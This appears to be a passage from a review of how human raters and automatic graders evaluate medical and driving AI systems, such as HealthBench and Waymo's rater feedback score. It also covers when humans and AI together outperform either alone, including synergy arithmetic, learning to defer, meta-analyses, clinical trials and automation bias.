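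*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared a program with human coders on 100 statements. The program and the coders agreed on 81% of the statements, and kappa was 0.61. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used three language models to sort grading criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they put most criteria into the same category, so a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.43.

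*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) therefore reports another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two doctors who each passed 90 answers, this estimate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, and AC1 is 0.83. The same ratings can look poor or very good depending on the statistic, so it helps to look at the counts. At least one doctor failed 17 of the answers, and both failed only 3 of those, which is poor agreement if the purpose is to catch bad answers.

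Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from a shared mistake. Two doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook may agree on every case and still make the same errors. In the terms used for questionnaires, agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer questions about health. It is one of the largest examples of assessment that combines human raters with automatic scores.

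1. OpenAI assembled 5,000 conversations. A language model wrote most of them from lists that physicians had drawn up.
2. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for the individual conversations. Gumus puts the total at 48,562 criteria.
3. The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli and colleagues give the examples of +7 for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and −8 for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.
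4. The model under test writes the next reply in the conversation.
5. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether the reply meets each criterion.
6. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the highest possible total.

Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 7, 5, 3 and −8 points, the last for harmful advice. A reply that meets the first two gets 12 of a possible 15 points, or 80%. If it also contains the harmful advice, its score drops to 4 of 15, or 27%.

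The physicians choose the criteria and how much each one counts, and the machine applies them thousands of times. Agnoli and colleagues used the criteria to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% of those for completeness. Where physicians had anticipated a particular false or harmful claim, 22% of the summaries contained it.

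OpenAI also checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. The grader had a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the criteria that a reply met and one for finding those it did not. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other.

The physicians often disagreed with each other, so a grader that agrees with them as well as they agree among themselves is less reassuring than it sounds. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that they were split on 22.5% of the cases. Most of the variation in the judgements depended on the particular case. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4%, so a few strict or lenient doctors did not cause the disagreement. The odds of a split more than doubled when a question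 was ambiguous or left out relevant information, but did not rise when the medical evidence was uncertain. OpenAI could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by describing patients more fully, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

The check also covers only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, not the thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations. Another grader can do well on the check and still produce quite different scores. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the model Gemma-4-31B agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.698 against 0.672). Yet on the full benchmark, it gave another model a score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published.

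*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, has the same problem. GPT-5.1 agreed with two groups of physicians about as well as the groups agreed with each other (macro-F1 averaged 0.76, against 0.77 between the groups). But GPT-5.1 marked 37% of the criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51% and 54%. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, even when the graders agree this closely.

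The choice of grader can also change how systems rank. Gumus tested four systems that search the medical literature and summarise the evidence. Two grader models agreed on 94% of their decisions but often differed over a heavy penalty for citing an irrelevant source, which changed the systems' ranking. In an earlier trial, the grader had penalised 14 of 30 blank answers for refusing to answer. Gumus found this only by submitting blank answers as a test, and then reworded the criterion.

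Written criteria seem to help a machine judge as physicians would. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from a grader given criteria correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model that judged the replies without criteria. But a program generated the criteria and physicians only approved them, so the result is stronger evidence for setting criteria in advance than for having physicians write them.

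### Errors the criteria miss

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether such scores fall when a reply contains a serious mistake. They had one language model answer questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, and had another insert a single error into each answer without changing the rest. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and drugs the patient should not take. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, looked at 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

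The score usually did not change. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original answer beat the faulty one, counting a tie as half a win. The result for HealthBench was 0.599, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost.

A criterion catches an error only if it covers the fact that is wrong. If a physician's criterion awards points for the right drug, a reply that recommends a hundred times the right dose may still earn them. The reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and treatment thresholds could matter, but the criteria were particularly bad at catching these errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument about incomplete goals therefore applies equally to a list of criteria written by human experts.

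HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, contains 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the scoring adjusts for length because long replies can gain points simply by including more material. The questions average about two criteria each, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench. Farrow and colleagues found that the scores distinguished original answers from faulty ones at a rate close to chance.

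The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The product met more of the listed criteria than the physicians did, which is an achievement, although OpenAI built both the product and the test. The scores are not good evidence that the product makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

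Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that splits an answer into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs with tied scores. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the experiment measures how well the criteria catch mistakes, not how often models make them. Farrow and colleagues sensibly conclude that automatic evaluation should complement review by clinicians in high-stakes uses.

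### Raters looking for bias

Fairness formulas are based on counts of errors, so they are hard to apply to a paragraph of medical advice. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, used human raters instead. They created EquityMedQA, a set of 4,619 questions likely to provoke biased answers, and put questions from it to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. Physicians, health equity specialists and members of the public gave 17,099 ratings, looking for six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced question.

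The equity specialists found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions and in 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. Raters also found considerably more bias than in earlier work on Med-PaLM 2 that had used one general question about bias. Difficult questions and a detailed list of what to look for therefore both helped raters find bias. The questions that language models wrote generally provoked less bias than the ones people wrote.

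The result also depended on who did the rating. On one mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and equity specialists in 22.0%. Members of the public reported bias more often than either group, and younger people did so more often than older people. On EquityMedQA itself, the two expert groups were close, at 14.1% and 12.6%. Researchers must also decide how to combine the ratings, because counting an answer as biased when any rater reports bias gives a much higher rate than requiring a majority.

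Agreement within each group was modest by one statistic and poor by another. Pfohl and colleagues point out that people with different expertise and experience may notice different problems, so the disagreement need not mean that the raters were careless.

Raters can also agree on a wrong answer, which is harder to detect than disagreement. One of Med-PaLM 2's answers repeated a myth that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists reported bias in it, so by majority vote either group would have rated the answer unbiased. Pfohl and colleagues noticed the error because the question came from an earlier study of known racial misconceptions. They had no such reference for most of the other answers, and they acknowledge that the true rate of bias may be higher than their raters reported. Researchers need evidence from outside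 the panel, such as published research or patients' later outcomes, to find errors that raters share.

### A review without a score

Experts can also review a system without scoring it. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) does this for software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen. The city's dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, so they could not guide those callers through chest compressions while an ambulance was on its way. Since autumn 2020, the software has helped them recognise an arrest during the call.

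The review followed a procedure called Z-Inspection. The organisers first check for conflicts of interest and assemble a team, which here included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, heart specialists and patient representatives. The team works through scenarios of how people will use the system and describes its concerns in its own words. It then sorts them under four principles and seven requirements, such as fairness and human oversight, set out by a European Commission expert group, and checks the evidence for claims about the system. Finally, it makes recommendations and proposes ways to monitor the system.

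Letting experts use their own words at the start is a good way to address the weakness that Farrow and colleagues found in fixed criteria. A lawyer could ask who is responsible if a dispatcher ignores a correct warning, even if no checklist includes that question. But a different team might raise different concerns, and without a score it is hard to compare two systems or measure whether two teams agree.

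Zicari and colleagues call independence a cornerstone of the procedure, but they also describe this review as a self-assessment, which independent experts carried out with the people responsible for the system. Two of the 40 authors worked for Copenhagen's emergency services, and one of them had led the work on the software. Insiders can supply data and explain how dispatchers work, but their involvement makes a favourable verdict less convincing. The 2021 article was also published before the assessment was finished.

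### Rating a car's planned path

The clearest example in driving of combining human ratings with automatic scores comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a scooter falling over in front of the car, for testing end-to-end driving systems. In these systems, a single model turns camera images directly into a path for the car.

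Human raters find the moment when the car must make an important decision. A program proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds and narrows them to about a dozen. The raters choose three, at least one of which must be good, and score each out of 10. They deduct 2 points if the car would drive unsafely, break the law or react too late on that path, and 1 point if it would brake unnecessarily or make poor progress. They can deduct more when a path has several faults.

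A program can then score any system's planned path without asking the raters again. It compares the plan with each rated path after three and five seconds. At ordinary speeds, the plan may be up to 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. These limits shrink at low speeds, down to half. A plan within the limits gets the rated path's score, and one outside them gets

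score = rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1),

where *d* is the distance divided by the limit, sideways or lengthwise, whichever is larger. The program takes the best match among the three rated paths at each time, averages the two results and raises anything below 4 to 4. The final figure is called the rater feedback score.

Suppose a plan is closest to a path that the raters gave 10. After three seconds the plan is 1.2 metres to the side of that path, so *d* is 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. After five seconds it is 1.5 metres to the side, which is within the limit, so the score is 10. The average of the two scores is about 8.2.

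The usual alternative is the average distance between the plan and the path the car took. This measure treats one path as the only right answer. If the car in the recording steered around a box on the road, a plan to stop safely in front of the box would have a large distance error.

Across 19 submitted systems, distance error and rater feedback score were only loosely related. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower rater feedback score than most of the others, while HMVLM had a larger distance error than many but one of the best rater feedback scores. The training objective also seems to affect the rater feedback score. Poutine, which was trained to raise that score, reached 7.99, and AutoVLA, which was trained to reduce distance error, reached 7.56, although the two systems also learned from different data.

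Xu and colleagues conclude that distance error alone is not enough. Their argument that several paths can be equally good is convincing, but the different rankings alone do not show which measure is a better guide to safety. To check their score, they gave a model more relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts at each plan, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This is encouraging, but they did not test whether systems with higher scores crash less.

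The minimum score of 4 also makes the worst plans hard to identify. In one scene, all three rated paths turned left and the system planned to turn right, but it still got 4. A system that scored 8 in 95% of scenes and 4 in the rest would average 7.8, and so could a system that was mediocre in every scene. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports similar averages for recent systems. A safe plan can also get 4 if it is unlike all three rated paths, so Waymo's score can penalise good solutions that raters didn't expect. By contrast, HealthBench's criteria tend to miss unexpected errors. People would need to review individual results from both, especially the lowest driving scores.

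### Felt risk and measured risk

Engineers often measure danger on the road by time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) counts anything below three seconds as critical. But if a car follows 10 metres behind another at the same high speed, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is undefined, although the car will probably crash if the one in front brakes hard. Xu and colleagues add that the measure is difficult to apply to something like a flock of birds.

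In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people short clips of an automated car on a motorway and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each. They used the 141,628 ratings to estimate how the sense of danger rose and fell during each event, then trained a neural network to predict it from the vehicles' movements. The network relied more on signs of conflict with another vehicle while the sense of danger was rising, and more on signs of stability as it fell. A single threshold for time to collision is therefore unlikely to reproduce people's judgements.

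One rating per clip also loses information, because a brief fright and a long period of unease can get the same rating. He and colleagues checked their estimates against data from 25 people who had rated risk continuously in a driving simulator. The correlation between the estimates and these ratings averaged 0.72 across nine events.

These ratings measure how dangerous the driving felt to people watching a video, not how likely a crash was. The feeling is still worth measuring. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) points out that drivers who misjudge the risk may take over from the system unnecessarily. If a manoeuvre feels dangerous but the measured safety margins are large, the manufacturer may only need to make it smoother. A manoeuvre that feels comfortable but leaves almost no margin is more serious, because passengers will not complain about it and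 raters may approve it.

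## Theory and laboratory experiments on joint human and machine decisions

The raters in those studies judge a system from outside, but a person who makes a decision together with a machine helps determine what happens to the patient or the vehicle.

One argument for combining human and machine decisions is that people and machines make different mistakes. A tumour detector does not get tired, but it may misread a scan that shows a pacemaker, which would not trouble a radiologist. People may also have information that the machine lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who has the patient's medical records while the software has only the chest X-ray. Many people also want a doctor or driver to remain answerable for the outcome, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A hospital could accept this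 argument about responsibility even if the software alone made fewer mistakes. Researchers can test the first two arguments, because they imply that people and machines make better decisions together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses two standards for success: augmentation, where the person and machine together do better than the person alone, and synergy, where they do better than either alone. Augmentation is enough where law or ethics rule out leaving the decision to a machine. Elsewhere, a hospital that wants the fewest errors needs synergy, because without it the person or the machine alone would do at least as well.

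### The condition for synergy

Suppose a radiologist and a program each judge whether scans show cancer. The program is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 80%. Their errors are independent, which means the radiologist is no more likely to be wrong on the scans the program gets wrong than on the others.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 72% | 8% |
| Radiologist wrong | 18% | 2% |

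There are only two possible answers, so whenever the two disagree, one of them is right. They disagree on 18% + 8% = 26% of scans. If the radiologist makes the final decision and never changes an answer that the program shares, then

accuracy = 72% + 26% × *q*,

where *q* is how often the radiologist sides with the right answer in a disagreement.

A radiologist who always chose correctly would reach 98% accuracy, and one who tossed a coin would reach 85%, which is augmentation but not synergy. To beat the program's 90%, *q* must exceed 18/26, or about 69%. Always accepting the program's answer makes *q* exactly 18/26 and the accuracy 90%, so the radiologist can beat the program only by overruling it selectively. Out of 100 scans, a radiologist who wrongly overrules the program on four must correctly overrule it on at least five of the eight where it is wrong to come out ahead.

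Augmentation needs a *q* of only 8/26, or about 31%, so a pair can easily achieve it without synergy. Synergy becomes harder to achieve as the program improves. If the program were right 97% of the time and the radiologist still 80%, the program would be right in 89% of their disagreements, so the radiologist would have to choose correctly in more than 89% of them. If both were right 90% of the time, any *q* above 50% would produce synergy.

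The assumption that the radiologist and the program make errors independently is optimistic, because a tiny tumour is hard for both to detect, and a program that learned from radiologists' labels may have learned their mistakes. The next table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 80% but changes how often both are wrong about the same scan.

| Both wrong | They disagree | *q* needed to beat the program | Highest possible accuracy |
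|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | over 67% | 100% |
| 2% (independent) | 26% | over 69% | 98% |
| 6% | 18% | over 78% | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | impossible | 90% |

In the last row, the radiologist misjudges every scan that the program misjudges, so the radiologist cannot correct any of the program's errors. To predict whether a pair will achieve synergy, a hospital therefore needs to know how accurate the radiologist and the program each are, how much their errors overlap, and how well its radiologists choose when they disagree with the program.

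### Sending each case to a person or a machine

A hospital can avoid these disagreements by having only one party judge each scan. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, describe how to do this for pneumonia on chest X-rays, using an approach called learning to defer. Engineers train two pieces of software together. A classifier makes a diagnosis, and a "rejector" decides for each X-ray whether the classifier or the radiologist should answer. The aim is to minimise the error of the whole arrangement:

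P[(1 − *r*(*x*)) × *m*(*x*) + *r*(*x*) × *h* ≠ *y*].

Here *x* is the X-ray, *m*(*x*) is the classifier's answer, *h* is the radiologist's answer and *y* is the correct answer. The rejector's output, *r*(*x*), is 1 if the X-ray goes to the radiologist and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms is always zero.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 X-rays are routine and 200 show patients who have had lung surgery, which the classifier handles badly.

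| Accuracy | Routine (800) | After surgery (200) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Radiologist | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Each case to the better judge | 95% | 88% | 93.6% |

This arrangement achieves synergy even though the radiologist is the weaker judge overall, and it cuts the radiologist's reading by four-fifths. Engineers can also limit the share of cases sent to the radiologist, or require the whole arrangement to have the same error rate for every demographic group.

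A simpler method is to train the classifier in the ordinary way, estimate where the radiologist is likely to err, and send each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Mozannar and colleagues train the classifier together with the rule that assigns cases, so that the classifier can adapt to the radiologist. It can then do poorly on cases that the radiologist handles well and use its limited capacity for the others.

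The method needs training data that includes both a radiologist's answer and the correct answer for each X-ray. The correct answer might come from a consensus of three or more other radiologists. Such data is expensive, and it may go out of date when the hospital hires new staff. The rejector also receives only the classifier's input, so it cannot use the patient's records to decide whether to send a case to the radiologist, although the information in those records was one of the main reasons for involving a person.

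Mozannar and colleagues proved a further, mathematical limit for simple classifiers and rejectors, each of which divides the cases with a single straight boundary. Even when a perfect pair of this kind exists, no efficient method can always find a pair noticeably better than tossing a coin, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, contrary to a widely held assumption in computer science. This result concerns the worst possible data, so it does not rule out the approach in practice. They also developed an exact method for problems of moderate size and a faster approximate one that did well on a range of real datasets.

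### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule for combining the radiologist's and the program's probabilities is safe in general, even if both sets of probabilities are calibrated. For example, the hospital could average the probabilities, or follow the radiologist or the program, whichever is more confident. Such rules would take much less work because the hospital could skip the training.

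A small invented example shows what can go wrong. A radiologist and a program each assess the same 70 patients.

| Radiologist's estimate | Program's estimate | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 6 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 54 |

The radiologist and the program are both perfectly calibrated. The radiologist gives ten patients a 60% chance of illness and the other 60 a 10% chance, and six patients in each group are ill. The same is true of the program. If both classify patients as ill when the estimated chance is above 50%, each is correct for 60 of the 70 patients, or 86%.

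Now suppose the hospital follows either the radiologist or the program, whichever is more confident. An estimate of 10% is further from 50% than 60% is, so the hospital declares all 12 patients in the first two rows healthy, although all of them are ill. It also declares the four healthy patients in the third row ill. It is right about 54 patients, or 77%, which is worse than either the radiologist or the program alone. Averaging the estimates gives the same result.

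Peng and colleagues proved that such a case exists for any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. That party is then always right, so the other can safely defer to it. This suggests letting one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough to justify an override, because the 5% of cases in which that party is wrong may be the ones in which the two disagree.

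The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't show that averaging usually fails. Combining opinions works well when errors are independent, as in the classic result that a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than a single juror. It also works when someone has studied how the two parties behave together. A hospital with good records of the 70 patients would notice that every patient the two disagreed about was ill, and could use that to judge all similar cases correctly. Peng and colleagues point out that hospitals generally can't ensure that a doctor and a program err independently, so they see more promise in learning from joint records, as learning to defer does.

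### What the pooled experiments found

Researchers usually show people a machine's advice and let them decide what to do with it. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 such experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text or images. By 26 October 2026, they had covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review.

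The experiments measured different things, such as the accuracy of a diagnosis or the quality of an essay, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score of group 1 − average score of group 2) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small experiments. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gain of about 5 points. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

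| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Together, compared with the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Both reviews found augmentation on average, but neither found synergy. In the typical experiment, giving the task to the human or the machine alone, whichever was better at it, would have produced better results than combining them.

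The two figures for 2026 rest on very different amounts of evidence. The gain over people alone is an average of 1,955 effect sizes, but only 171 of these, from 54 experiments, could be used to compare people and AI together with whichever does better alone. In the other experiments, the researchers did not report how well the AI did by itself. Those experiments can show that AI helps people, but not whether the combination does better than the AI alone.

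Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, adding the AI produced synergy (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). They illustrate this with tasks from one study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for each task.

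| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The hotel figures fit the formula for synergy. If errors were independent, people and AI would have disagreed about roughly 48% of the reviews, and people would have needed to choose the right answer in 69% of these disagreements to beat the AI. The combined accuracy of 69% implies that they did so in only about 60%.

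Results in the 2024 review also depended on the kind of task. Decision tasks, which involved choosing between fixed options, led to losses (*g* = −0.27). Creating something, such as a text or an image, led to a gain that was not clearly different from zero (*g* = 0.19). Diagnosis and driving consist largely of decisions. In more than 95% of the combined systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but they are too few to support a conclusion.

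The 2026 review found better results for both augmentation and synergy when there was some division of labour. It also found more augmentation when the AI explained its output, whereas the 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 comparisons exploratory. They tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, which tends to produce false positives, and the link between division of labour and synergy (*p* = 0.031) is weak enough that it could be one.

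Some combinations do much better than both averages suggest, and others much worse. A statistic called *I*² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences instead of chance, and for synergy it was 98% in 2024 and 94% in 2026. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments from the 2026 synergy analysis, the average loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against synergy, because researchers decide whether the human or the machine is better after seeing their scores, which luck can affect.

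For the 2026 review, AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked 30 more. That agent agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring, but the checks covered few papers. The review also leaves out unpublished work, and smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some small studies with disappointing results were never published.

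Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 2024 figures describe experiments with mostly simple systems, not collaboration with current ones. The 2026 review covers only generative AI and found the same pattern, which partly answers this objection. Better AI may not increase synergy, because it will outperform people at more tasks, and adding a person has tended to make the result worse on such tasks.

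For doctors, the average benefit seems to be smaller. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that language models improved their diagnostic accuracy by a *g* of 0.20. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), an update with 42 studies put it at 0.22. Both figures compare doctors with and without a model, so they measure augmentation only. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten studies that met their stricter criteria. Scores that combined diagnosis and treatment rose by about 5 percentage points, but doctors with a model did not always do better than the model alone. Models also improved the quality of medical notes, although about 26% to 36% of the notes contained factual errors.

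### Doctors with written and simulated cases

Experiments can test for synergy directly by giving doctors and a language model the same written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave one group of physicians access to GPT-4 and let another use only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, well above that of the physicians who had access to it.

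Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the doctors had not known how to use the model. They set up a version of GPT-4 that makes its own diagnosis, lists where it and the doctor agree and differ, and criticises both diagnoses. Seventy American physicians worked on up to six cases based on real patients. Some saw the model's opinion before they answered. Others answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and could revise their answers after seeing the model's. Other physicians, who did not know where each answer came from, graded the answers on a 19-point scale.

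| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

This is clear augmentation. The gain was much larger than in the earlier trial, although the doctors in the second trial also had more experience with generative AI. There was no sign of synergy, as the model alone had the highest average, but the differences between it and the doctors who used it were small enough to be due to chance. For doctors who saw the model's opinion second, part of the gain may have come from looking at the case again, since no group reconsidered its answers without the model.

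When doctors answered first and then consulted the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital would want to know how serious those 12 declines were, because a few dangerous errors could outweigh many small improvements.

The doctors also influenced the model. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently, even when the doctor's answers were in the same message. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model answered first. When a second opinion copies the first, the two share more errors, which lowers the highest accuracy the pair can reach. Engineers could prevent this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers.

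The format of advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a radiology experiment, doctors who received a model's standard answer scored 5 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and doctors who received a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Simply showing people a model's output therefore does not reliably help them.

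Another weakness of written cases is that somebody has already asked the patient the right questions. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested doctors in conversation instead. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, a diagnostic assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

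With the assistant, the correct diagnosis was among the three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The improvement in the doctors' first choice was smaller and could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer. Doctors with the assistant did not do significantly better than the assistant alone, so this trial did not demonstrate synergy either. The doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in an ordinary surgery. The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

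The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 percentage points, and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter. However, the researchers classified a case as hard if unassisted doctors did badly on it. Some of those doctors will have done badly by chance, which would make the case look harder and the assistant look more helpful than they were.

This trial could check for over-reliance because the assistant also ran in the background of consultations where doctors could not see it. When doctors could see the assistant, its main suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and in 29 of these (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. When they could not, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctor made the same mistake in 19 (40%). Much of the apparent over-reliance therefore came from cases that were hard for both doctors and the software.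 The estimated difference was 17 percentage points, but with so few cases the true effect of seeing a wrong suggestion could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points.

### Automation bias

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice produce stronger evidence of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation, and calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of it in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

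| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a person will catch the machine's errors. The problem would arise less often in practice than in the experiment, because the researchers deliberately made 30% of the later suggestions wrong.

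A doctor might still learn from experience that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026). Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. The classification was meaningless, because both groups recovered at the same rate. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

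| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "barely sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
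| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians often withheld an effective drug from patients with the wrong label. In the second, they prescribed a useless one and believed that it worked. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. Physicians in the first experiment were also asked how reliable the AI seemed, and their answers did not predict how much the label affected their prescriptions, so here too a trust questionnaire was a poor guide to reliance.

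The second experiment combines two errors, only one of which involves the AI. Physicians rated the drug at about 68 for "highly sensitive" patients, close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. They may have judged the drug by how many treated patients got better, without comparing them with the untreated ones, a mistake people also make when no AI is involved. The difference of about 20 points between their ratings for the two groups of patients is better evidence that the labels influenced the physicians.

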